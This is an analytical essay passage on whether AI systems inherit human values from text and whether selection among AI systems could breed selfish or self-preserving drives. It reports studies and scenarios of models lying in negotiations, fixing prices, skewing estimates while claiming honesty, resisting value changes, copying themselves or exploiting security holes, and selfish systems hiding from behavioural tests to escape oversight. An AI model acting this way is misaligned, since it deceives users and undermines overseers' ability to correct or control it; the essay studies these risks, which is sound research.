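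After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time, compared with about 20% for GPT-4o, an older and less capable model. Perhaps a more capable model draws broader conclusions from the same examples, but the two models also differ in other ways. Neither became malicious merely by being capable. Training on bad examples had a larger effect on the newer model, and engineers can leave such examples out.

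Greater capability can also weaken a coupling. In the arithmetic example, suggestions were right 75% of the time and the model's own answers 40% of the time, so following suggestions earned more reward. If the model's own answers were right 95% of the time, relying on them would earn more under the same reward, and a training step of the same strength would reduce the model's tendency to follow suggestions from 20% to 19.36%.

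## What existing language models show about values learned from human text

Language models learn from text written by people, whose ancestors had to eat, raise young and compete for rank. A model could therefore pick up human drives from that text without having evolved. Researchers can test for this directly by asking existing models questions, giving them tasks and comparing different versions.

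Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a network trained on human text absorbs human values along with human knowledge. But Yudkowsky and Soares think it can learn everything about human values without adopting any of them.

### Predicting people without resembling them

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a network in training faces a very different problem from the one our ancestors faced. An ancestor who betrayed a friend could lose allies or mates, whereas a network only has to predict what people will write about betrayal. They compare the network to a being shut in a box with trillions of examples of conversation between two extremely alien creatures, and trillions of hours to learn to predict them. The being would need some intelligence to succeed, but it would not have to want what the creatures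 want. Similarly, a network does not have to become friendly to predict friendly people, just as it does not have to become drunk to predict drunk people.

This shows that a good predictor need not share the values it predicts, but not that networks never come to share them. Developers also use a language model's predictions as actions. A network that writes a drunk character's lines is not drunk, but if engineers connect those lines to a car's controls, the car will still swerve. For many practical purposes, whether the network itself is friendly matters less than whether it reliably behaves as a friendly character would.

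Both sides of the disagreement expect language models to converse in a friendly way, so friendly conversation can't settle it. A network trained only on human text is more informative. If the text alone were enough to give a network human values, those values should already influence what this network does. Researchers can also test whether a model's values affect text that isn't supposed to express them, and whether the model acts on its values when nobody has asked about them.

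### Characters learned from text

Developers first train a language model's network to predict text, a stage called pre-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that this teaches the network to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, based on real people, fictional people, and real and fictional AI systems. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, and David secretly wants the same job, the network has to represent what each of them wants. On this view, post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute goals and beliefs to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, even if it is doubtful whether the network itself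 has any.

Some odd behaviour fits this account well. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Training seems unlikely to reward panic that makes a model play badly, but a network that had learned how people behave under pressure might well reproduce it.

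Marks and colleagues also cite work by Lu and others, who found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same pattern exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that the evidence may make their account look stronger than it is, because researchers may find structures left over from pre-training easier to interpret than new ones.

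The most direct evidence that models inherit values from text comes from an experiment by Tice and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues also cite. Adding descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of AI systems behaving well made it behave better.

A model can also learn drives from human text that people don't have. In one test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, and the model went on to name the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, which is a familiar example from writing about dangerous AI. The model was completing a sentence the researchers had started, so this is poor evidence that it wanted to make paperclips. But it does show that a network can learn from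 human text to play characters with goals that no animal evolved.

Another of their tests bears on what pre-training does. In a written dialogue, a person offers two tasks and tosses a coin to choose between them. Heads means a harmless probability problem about dice, and tails means a program to help poison a city's water supply. The text breaks off before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues found the same tendency across 50 versions with different tasks, some of which assigned the preferred task to tails. The pre-trained network that Sonnet 4.5 was made from typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

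That network's training text presumably included a great deal about the wrongness of mass poisoning, yet the network treated the coin as fair. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view of pre-training, at least in this test. After post-training, however, the preference spread beyond the Assistant's own lines and affected the words of the person tossing the coin.

People who work on language models disagree about whether the network behind the Assistant has goals of its own. Some imagine a "shoggoth", an alien creature that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. Others compare the network to an operating system that runs a simulation and has no goals. The coin test is some evidence against the strictest version of the operating system view, because a neutral simulator should keep the coin fair. It also gives little support to the shoggoth view, since the preference it revealed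 was one the Assistant already had. Marks and colleagues do not think the existing evidence settles the question.

### Whether preferences form a coherent whole

If a model has values, its choices should be consistent with one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly had each model choose the one it preferred from a pair. They then looked for a utility function that would rank all the outcomes on a single scale.

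Because models sometimes answer the same question differently, the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. If they differ by 2, it should do so about 98% of the time. The better these predictions match the model's real choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

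More capable models had more coherent preferences. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in fewer than 1% of sets. The value that more capable models placed on a gamble was also more consistent with the values they placed on its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

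More capable models also ranked the outcomes more similarly. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models' pre-training texts overlap, which would be evidence of inheritance. But companies also post-train their models to be similar kinds of assistant, which could have the same effect. Comparing the models before post-training would help separate the two explanations.

Some of the preferences look like animal drives. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and many models moderately favoured outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves spread. But more capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, and their preference for other kinds of power did not change with capability. The results therefore do not show a general desire for power that grows with intelligence.

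More capable models were also more averse to having their values changed. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and the more capable models particularly disliked reversals of their strongest preferences. Instrumental convergence predicts something like this, but there is a simpler explanation. Some of these futures, such as one in which an AI prefers a disaster to a pet parrot, sound bad to almost anyone, so a model could rank them low without caring about its own goals as such. The researchers say their results do not indicate that the models actively resist such changes.

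One of the method's most striking results was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the model ranked lives this way because it had to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale with four answers, each of which favoured one side, and it again ranked some countries above others. When they added a fifth answer for no preference, it chose that answer every time.

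Khan and colleagues conclude that the model's answers result largely from how researchers ask. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have learned in post-training to give the neutral answer because it is polite, and forced choices may reveal a real bias. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not estimate exchange rates, so they did not test the ten-to-one figure directly. A slight preference that matters only when a model has to choose could explain a ranking of countries, but not trading ten lives for one.

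Other work suggests that preferences depend on the setting. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) found that minor changes of context could substantially alter the preferences a model expressed. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to put numbers on a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for each of two items and how much they would pay to exchange one for the other. No single utility function could accurately reproduce the answers. A model's own preferences might be more consistent than its judgements about someone else's, but the result shows that coherence in simple choices need not extend to every kind of question.

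### Whether models act on their preferences

A coherent ranking might only reflect a consistent way of answering questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They first repeated the choice experiment on seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices set aside for checking, so the rankings were highly coherent.

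They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese text. They presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome was near the top of that model's own ranking in one version and near the bottom in the other. Three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which was which. If the ranking motivated the model, the entry written for the better outcome should usually have won. It won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is not significantly better than chance.

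When the instructions stressed how important it was to do well, the resulting entry won 77% of comparisons with one written without that encouragement, so the models could write better and the judges could notice. Values also made a difference in one case. When winning would fund something harmful, the entry won only about 40% of comparisons with one written with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that post-training had probably taught models to avoid. Together with the coin test, this suggests that the values developers reinforce have the most influence on a model's behaviour, while many of the finer preferences that appear in forced choices may have little.

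However, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues found in *Value Leakage* (2026) that models' values can affect their work even when users want an unbiased answer. In one experiment, a user asked for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause. In one case, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million, revised its assumptions several times and answered 36 million, while repeatedly saying that it was giving its honest best estimate.

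In the giraffe question, the model could bring about the better outcome just by giving a different number, whereas in the writing competition it had to write a better entry, which still might not win. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results, but probably not all of it. In a further exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

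Some of these biases resemble group loyalty. When a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned a possible investment, Claude models gave a lower probability if the investment was in Anthropic than if it was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. These differences are more likely to come from how each company trains its assistant than from loyalty absorbed from human writing, since the three families' training texts presumably overlap a great deal. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, for example, cover how it should relate to Anthropic.

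Many of the biases were small. Betley and colleagues often inferred a model's values from the same behaviour they used those values to explain. They do not assume that a model pursues those values in other situations.

### Safety scores, ability and altered values

If learning more from human text also gave models better values, more capable models should be safer. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability. Heylighen cites research suggesting that models better at reasoning are also better at moral reasoning, and considers this good news.

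High scores on such tests are weaker evidence than they seem. A question about a moral dilemma tests whether a model knows which answer people approve of, and a capable predictor should know that even if it doesn't share their values, as a clever con artist could. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore expect scores to rise as confidently as Heylighen could.

Results are more mixed on measurements that depend less on knowing the right answer. More capable models in Mazeika's study were more opposed to coercive power but less willing to accept changes to their values. Later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more often with their grader against users and developers. Betley and colleagues found dishonesty in Claude models that Anthropic had reported to be highly honest overall.

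Altering a model's values is a better test of whether its abilities depend on them. People have changed the trained values of many finished models, sometimes drastically, and the models have generally kept most of their abilities. A model that has stopped caring whom its work might hurt can still write programs and solve equations. This is good evidence for the orthogonality thesis at the level of ability current models have reached, since their capable thinking does not seem to depend on the particular values their developers gave them.

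But the altered models had already learned from human text, and they still contain information about what people value. Altering them therefore does not show that a network could become capable without human values in the first place. To test that, researchers would have to train one from the start on text that did not express those values, and it is hard to imagine what such text would look like.

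### A map of minds

Solé and colleagues place existing models, robots and animals on a map of cognition with three axes: how much computation a system performs, how complex its interactions with other agents are, and how much agency it has. Animals spread widely along the agency axis, from very simple organisms to humans. Artificial systems cluster where computation is high and agency is low, with a large gap between them and animals of similar computational power.

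The definition of agency determines whether the map shows, as it first appears to, that intelligence and drives are separate in machines. Solé and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to regulate its interactions with the world so as to maintain itself. In their formal version, V measures how far a system is from breaking down or dying, and J is the expected total of V over some period. The system's agency is the degree to which J depends on its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions.

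Suppose a bacterium has a 90% chance of surviving the day if it swims towards food and 20% if it swims at random. A chess program has a 99% chance of still being on its owner's computer tomorrow, whether it plays well or badly. By this definition, the bacterium has a good deal of agency and the program has almost none.

Part of the gap therefore follows from the definition. People keep AI systems running, and can copy, pause and restart them, so the systems' own actions make little difference to their survival. Solé and colleagues attribute the gap to these facts, and add that people set the systems' objectives. An engineer could close some of the gap without changing how a system processes information, for example by shutting it down unless it earned enough to pay for its electricity.

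Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about what one prefers. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to run a business and maximise its profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. This behaviour shows a lot of agency in their sense but very little in Solé's, because the model would have gone on existing if the business had failed.

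The map is also qualitative. Solé and colleagues call it a conceptual space and placed systems on it by judgement, so the width of the gap is not a measurement. The map illustrates that machines can perform a great deal of computation without having to keep themselves alive. It does not show whether machines have goals, or whether they would protect themselves to achieve them.

### Systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning

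All the language models in these experiments learned from human text before any other training. Other systems, such as the programs that mastered chess and Go through self-play, never learn from people. These programs had no human characters to draw on, so findings about personas do not apply to them, and inheritance from text cannot explain anything they pursue.

The most capable current systems are somewhere in between, since developers pre-train them on text and then use a great deal of reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect such a system to remain mostly a human-like character. First, post-training may mainly bring out abilities the network already has. The evidence for this is mixed. In one study, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Second,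 adapting an existing character is simpler than developing a new kind of agent. They compare this to how evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates.

They expect the first reason to weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning. They are less sure about the second, but think a network might depart from its human-like characters if it had to do work unlike anything people do in its training text, such as directly operating hundreds of factories at once. They have the impression that the persona account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they have no measurements to support this. Later models also learn from text about earlier chatbots, so their character may be based less and less on people.

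A system could also acquire a new goal while everything it wrote still sounded human. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers reward for keeping users engaged. It might learn to switch between characters until one held the user's attention. None of the characters would want to keep the user talking, but the system as a whole would behave as if it wanted to, and researchers who examined each character's values separately would not find that goal.

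## Whether competition among AI systems would bring the couplings back

Zador and LeCun expected AI to lack animal drives because it never went through natural selection. Their argument fails if natural selection starts to act on AI. People already copy and adapt the systems that do well and drop the others, so later systems might acquire such drives even if nobody wanted them to.

### The case that selection will shape AI

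The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: variation, inheritance, and differences in how many offspring the variants leave. None of these conditions requires genes or even living things.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI development will meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies, armies and private users want different agents, which provides variation. Developers build new systems by modifying old ones, and even when they train a network from scratch they reuse architectures and data that worked before, so each generation resembles the last. Finally, some systems spread more widely than others. A similar pattern occurred in web browsers when Internet Explorer lost its users and Microsoft eventually based its replacement on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

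Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to produce selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent can do everything the first can and can also commit profitable crimes when nobody is looking. If the second agent earns more, other companies will copy it. An agent that persuades its overseers never to switch it off will also stay in use longer. Since AI generations could take minutes, such traits might spread quickly. A few developers building altruistic agents would not prevent this, because less altruistic agents would outcompete theirs.

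The example works only if companies gain more from undetected crimes than they lose from detected ones. Hendrycks also lists being useful and merely appearing useful as traits that could help a system spread. Which trait spreads further depends on how well the people choosing between systems can tell them apart.

### Selection by breeders

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. They first argue that these conditions are only a minimum and that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, individuals inherit their traits from a few parents, and the changes between generations are mostly small and undirected. AI developers, however, borrow freely from their rivals, replace large parts of a system at once, and choose changes they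 expect to work.

The most important difference is who or what does the selecting. A wild animal that fights its rivals may get more food and leave more young, but a dog that attacks people may be killed before it can breed. Both cases meet Lewontin's conditions, yet selection favours aggression in one and docility in the other. Hendrycks ignores the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is crucial to which traits evolve. In their view, Hendrycks uses a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only when nobody guides the process.

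Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By that standard current AI is domesticated, since people decide which systems to develop and release. Belyaev's foxes show how much breeders can change an animal's response to people. But domesticated animals and AI systems aren't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could likewise select AI systems for being lethal.

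A market has many buyers and no single breeder, so it might produce results that nobody chose. In response, Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, where competition made flying safer because passengers and regulators punished airlines for accidents. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it can fail in many more ways and engineers poorly understand how it works. Animal and plant breeders also got much of what they wanted without understanding genetics, although some potato varieties turned out poisonous.

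Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) reported a surprise of this kind in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. In each population, 20 agents used the same Claude model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a task. In each of 25 rounds, the agents received the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. An agent that ran out of money was replaced by a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's. The agents had no memory and nobody told them the rules, so they could not plan around them.

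In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token, or small piece of text, they wrote. At the start they used about 309 tokens per answer, so an average agent lost 209 units a round and would have used up its initial 1,000 units in five rounds. By the end, agents used about 160 tokens per answer, and accuracy had fallen to 10%. Prompts had come to include instructions such as "You are a silent calculator." When the researchers instead replaced agents at random, accuracy did not fall, so the rewording alone did not cause the drop.

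Nobody had selected for wrong answers. Accuracy fell because it was strongly correlated with how many tokens an agent used (r = 0.82), a correlated response like those in animal breeding. The experiment shows that people can set the criteria for selection and still get a trait they did not want. It does not show selfishness evolving, and buyers who checked the answers would have rejected these agents.

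More worryingly, *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that language model agents drifted towards deception when they revised their own strategies while competing, even where honest strategies could succeed. The researchers attribute this to deceptive strategies carrying over better from one task to another. These agents changed their own strategies, whereas in Lewontin's account a population changes because some members leave more offspring. But if buyers kept choosing the agents that won, selection could spread the deceptive strategies.

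### Hiding selfishness from the breeder

Unlike a dog, an advanced AI might know what its breeders want. If it already had selfish aims, it could pretend to be docile until it was safe to stop. Boudry and Friederich agree that such an AI would try to subvert its own domestication, but they object that the argument is close to circular, because it explains how selfishness survives by assuming that it is already there. For natural selection to produce the selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against it.

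This is a good reply to the claim that selection would make domesticated AI selfish, but the selfishness could have another source. Through instrumental convergence, almost any goal can give an AI a reason to hide what it wants from people who might change it. Models can already adjust their behaviour to what they think earns approval, as the honesty test on OpenAI's o3 showed.

Selection could then make the problem worse. Suppose that out of 1,000 systems, 900 are docile, 80 are openly selfish and 20 are selfish but pretend to be docile. A test of behaviour removes the 80, which lowers the selfish share from 10% to about 2%. If each remaining selfish system then leaves 10% more copies per generation than a docile one, perhaps by manipulating its users, selfish systems will make up about 72% of the population after 50 generations. Developers could stop this at any point if they detected it,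 so the outcome depends on whether they can find signs of selfishness that these systems cannot hide.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Boudry and Friederich concede that natural selection could make AI systems as selfish as Hendrycks fears if the systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. They call this "going feral". AI systems that design their successors would not necessarily be feral, because they might plan their own evolution. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also predicts that people will keep some control at first by deciding which systems receive computing resources.

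In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which AI systems are selected by how well they spread.

Some of the evidence comes from programs that evolved inside computers. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, short programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, shorter programs that copied themselves faster spread first, followed by parasites that needed other programs in order to reproduce. Hyper-parasites and forms of immunity evolved next, followed by cooperation among some programs. Cheats then invaded the cooperators,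 according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. In Avida, a later system, researchers also rewarded programs for performing logical operations, and conflict between hosts and parasites repeatedly led to more complex functions.

Parasites evolved among Tierra's self-copying programs, which had nothing like intelligence, so selfish behaviour can evolve without it. This is strong evidence that an unsupervised population of such programs can produce parasites, but it does not show that current AI systems form such a population.

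Müller and colleagues think that AI is moving in that direction and that domestication offers little reassurance. Breeders mostly selected for traits such as milk yield, which did not help animals escape human control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might help AI escape it. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (condensed into a letter to the same journal in July 2026) that decades of selection have produced superhuman chess programs that are no harder to control. That example is weak, because a chess program acts only on a board and has no information about its owners. An AI agent that can write code and persuade people has far more ways to use its intelligence to resist control, if it has a reason to.

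The two sides also disagree about decentralisation. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, and some users will select versions that evade filters or hold people's attention. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry compares it to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who bred animals in different directions without any central plan. If a criminal breeds an AI for fraud, the result is harmful, but it still serves a human purpose. Boudry is right that selection by many people is still breeding. But the more copies exist outside anyone's supervision, the more chances a system has to spread because it is hard to remove.

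Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases it deliberately. Both sides agree that it would be hard to eliminate, because any imperfect attempt favours the variants that escape, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AI helping to hunt down the feral kind. One of his readers added that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, so feral AI might start out fairly docile too. That could delay selfishness, but selection could still favour it later.

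In *Reply to Boudry*, a short rejoinder published in July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that people can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security holes to do so without authorisation. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced this ability, but said the ability made a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. Given the stakes, they wanted regulation before the danger became obvious.

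In a further essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objected that demanding precaution can itself cause harm, as he thinks it did by delaying nuclear power. He also denied that language models really deceive anyone. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives predators in the biological sense, because the genes for those markings spread if the trick works. In his view, a deployed language model has no comparable stake, since its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone.

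That could change if people or other AI systems start copying the agents that succeed. To check for this, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators ask whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether changes to its prompts, memories or code persist, what produces those changes, what determines which versions continue, and what access the system has to computers and other resources. Pilgrim's agents had persistent, varied prompts and were under selection, but the researchers' software did the copying. An agent that could also obtain its own computing power and launch copies would be much closer to evolving outside human control.

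### Valuing intelligence for its own sake

If competition did take over, it might also affect AI systems' final goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay that draws on the philosopher Nick Land, accepts that a highly intelligent agent could care only about making paperclips, and that intelligence does not bring human morality. But it argues that when agents improve themselves and compete, those that value intelligence and keeping their options open will tend to displace those with narrow goals. On this view, means that help an agent succeed "harden into ends" that it pursues for their own sake.

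One reason it gives is that keeping a narrow goal puts an AI at a disadvantage. A paperclip-maker has to preserve its idea of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and resist altering its motives even when a change would make it more competitive. A rival whose goal is to become more intelligent doesn't have to do either.

Keeping its goal might put an AI system at only a small disadvantage. A paperclip-maker, for example, can postpone making paperclips and spend its time on research and defence, just as its rival does. Suppose keeping its goal slows its growth by 1%. Growing from one kilogram to the mass of ordinary matter in the observable universe, roughly 10⁵³ kilograms, takes about 176 doublings. A rival that had doubled 176 times would then be about 3.4 times as large as the paperclip-maker. That advantage would eliminate the paperclip-maker only if the larger agent could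 destroy the smaller one, or if competition continued for long enough after the growth had ended.

Animals show that means can become ends. Hunger helped their ancestors reproduce, and they want food without any thought of descendants. Natural selection had to work through such wants because animals could not work out what would help them reproduce. A cleverer agent can pursue resources purely as a means, as Yudkowsky argued about curiosity, and selection will not favour either motive if both produce the same behaviour. The difference matters when agents are too limited, or have too little time, to reason from their goals. Means are therefore most likely to become ends in early or cheap systems, rather than in the highly reflective ones the essay is about.

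The essay also cites people, whose desire for status and exploration has led them to mathematics and space travel. This is some evidence that goals broaden as minds become more capable. It is much weaker evidence that goals converge on intelligence, since people also apply their intelligence to religion, sport and raising families.

Competition also doesn't always favour intelligence. A commenter on the essay pointed out that ants are very successful, and that huge numbers of simple, quickly changing agents might outcompete a few brilliant ones. In Pilgrim's second market, selection favoured agents that thought less, because thinking cost money. An earlier essay, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, starts from the same kind of competition but concludes that continued existence is the only goal that would survive. That is the safer prediction, because competition favours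 intelligence only where intelligence helps a system last or spread.

A single early winner could also end the competition before any of this happened. If one paperclip-maker controlled all the resources, no rival could displace it for having an inefficient goal. The April essay calls this the real crux and replies that the winner would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its own descendants. Those tasks require intelligence, but the winner could value it only as a means. Selection could resume if the winner's copies began to differ and compete. To prevent that, the winner could check each copy against a master version and delete any whose goals had changed. This might be difficult if the copies had to keep learning, but the essay doesn't show that it would be impossible.

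### Which drives would return

Self-preservation is the trait that competition would most clearly favor. Where AI systems are copied without supervision, those that avoid deletion and acquire computing power will tend to become more common. But they need not protect themselves as animals do. A program that allows itself to be deleted after making ten copies could spread faster than one that resists deletion but stays on a single computer, so selection might produce a drive to preserve the lineage rather than the individual.

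Under human control, selection could instead favour AI that accepts being switched off, since most users don't want software that resists it. Heylighen expects selection for usefulness to make AI sycophantic rather than dominant. Sycophancy would resemble an animal's submission to a superior, but the system could flatter its users without caring what they thought of it.

Attachment and the desire for status are less likely to return. Parental bonds help animals whose young are helpless, but a copied program works as soon as it starts running. Rank matters when individuals meet repeatedly and the winners of contests get more resources. Some AI populations might meet these conditions, but competition alone does not guarantee them.

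Kindness needs more specific conditions. In McNally's prisoner's dilemma, a player scores 6 points for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, and 7 for defecting against a cooperator. Suppose two players meet again with probability w after each round, and each stops cooperating for good once the other defects. A player who always cooperates can expect a total of 6/(1 − w) points, and one who defects from the start can expect 7 + 2w/(1 − w). Cooperating therefore earns at least as many points if w is 0.2 or more.

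Now suppose one player is so strong that it gets 6.5 points even when both defect. It then does better by defecting in every round, however often the two meet. So repeated interaction can support cooperation between near equals, but it gives a far more powerful AI little reason to cooperate with people. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks also thinks the conditions for altruism are unlikely to hold once AI surpasses people in every aspect of thinking.

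Biologists also explain altruism by kinship, because an animal that helps its relatives helps copies of its own genes. Identical AI systems would be more closely related than a parent and child, so selection could favour systems that make great sacrifices for their copies. Such systems might be intensely loyal to their copies but have no concern for people or for other AI.

People could instead reward helpful systems, if they can recognise them. Suppose an AI gives up 1 unit of resources to serve people, and people give 3 units to every system they believe has served them. If they judge each system correctly with probability p, a helpful system gains 3p − 1 on average and a selfish one gains 3(1 − p). Helpful systems do better only if p is above two-thirds. A more detailed model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) also has a threshold, a minimum "targeting accuracy"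 below which natural selection favours zero alignment. Above such a threshold, helpful behaviour could spread, including among systems that would stop helping once people had nothing to offer in return.
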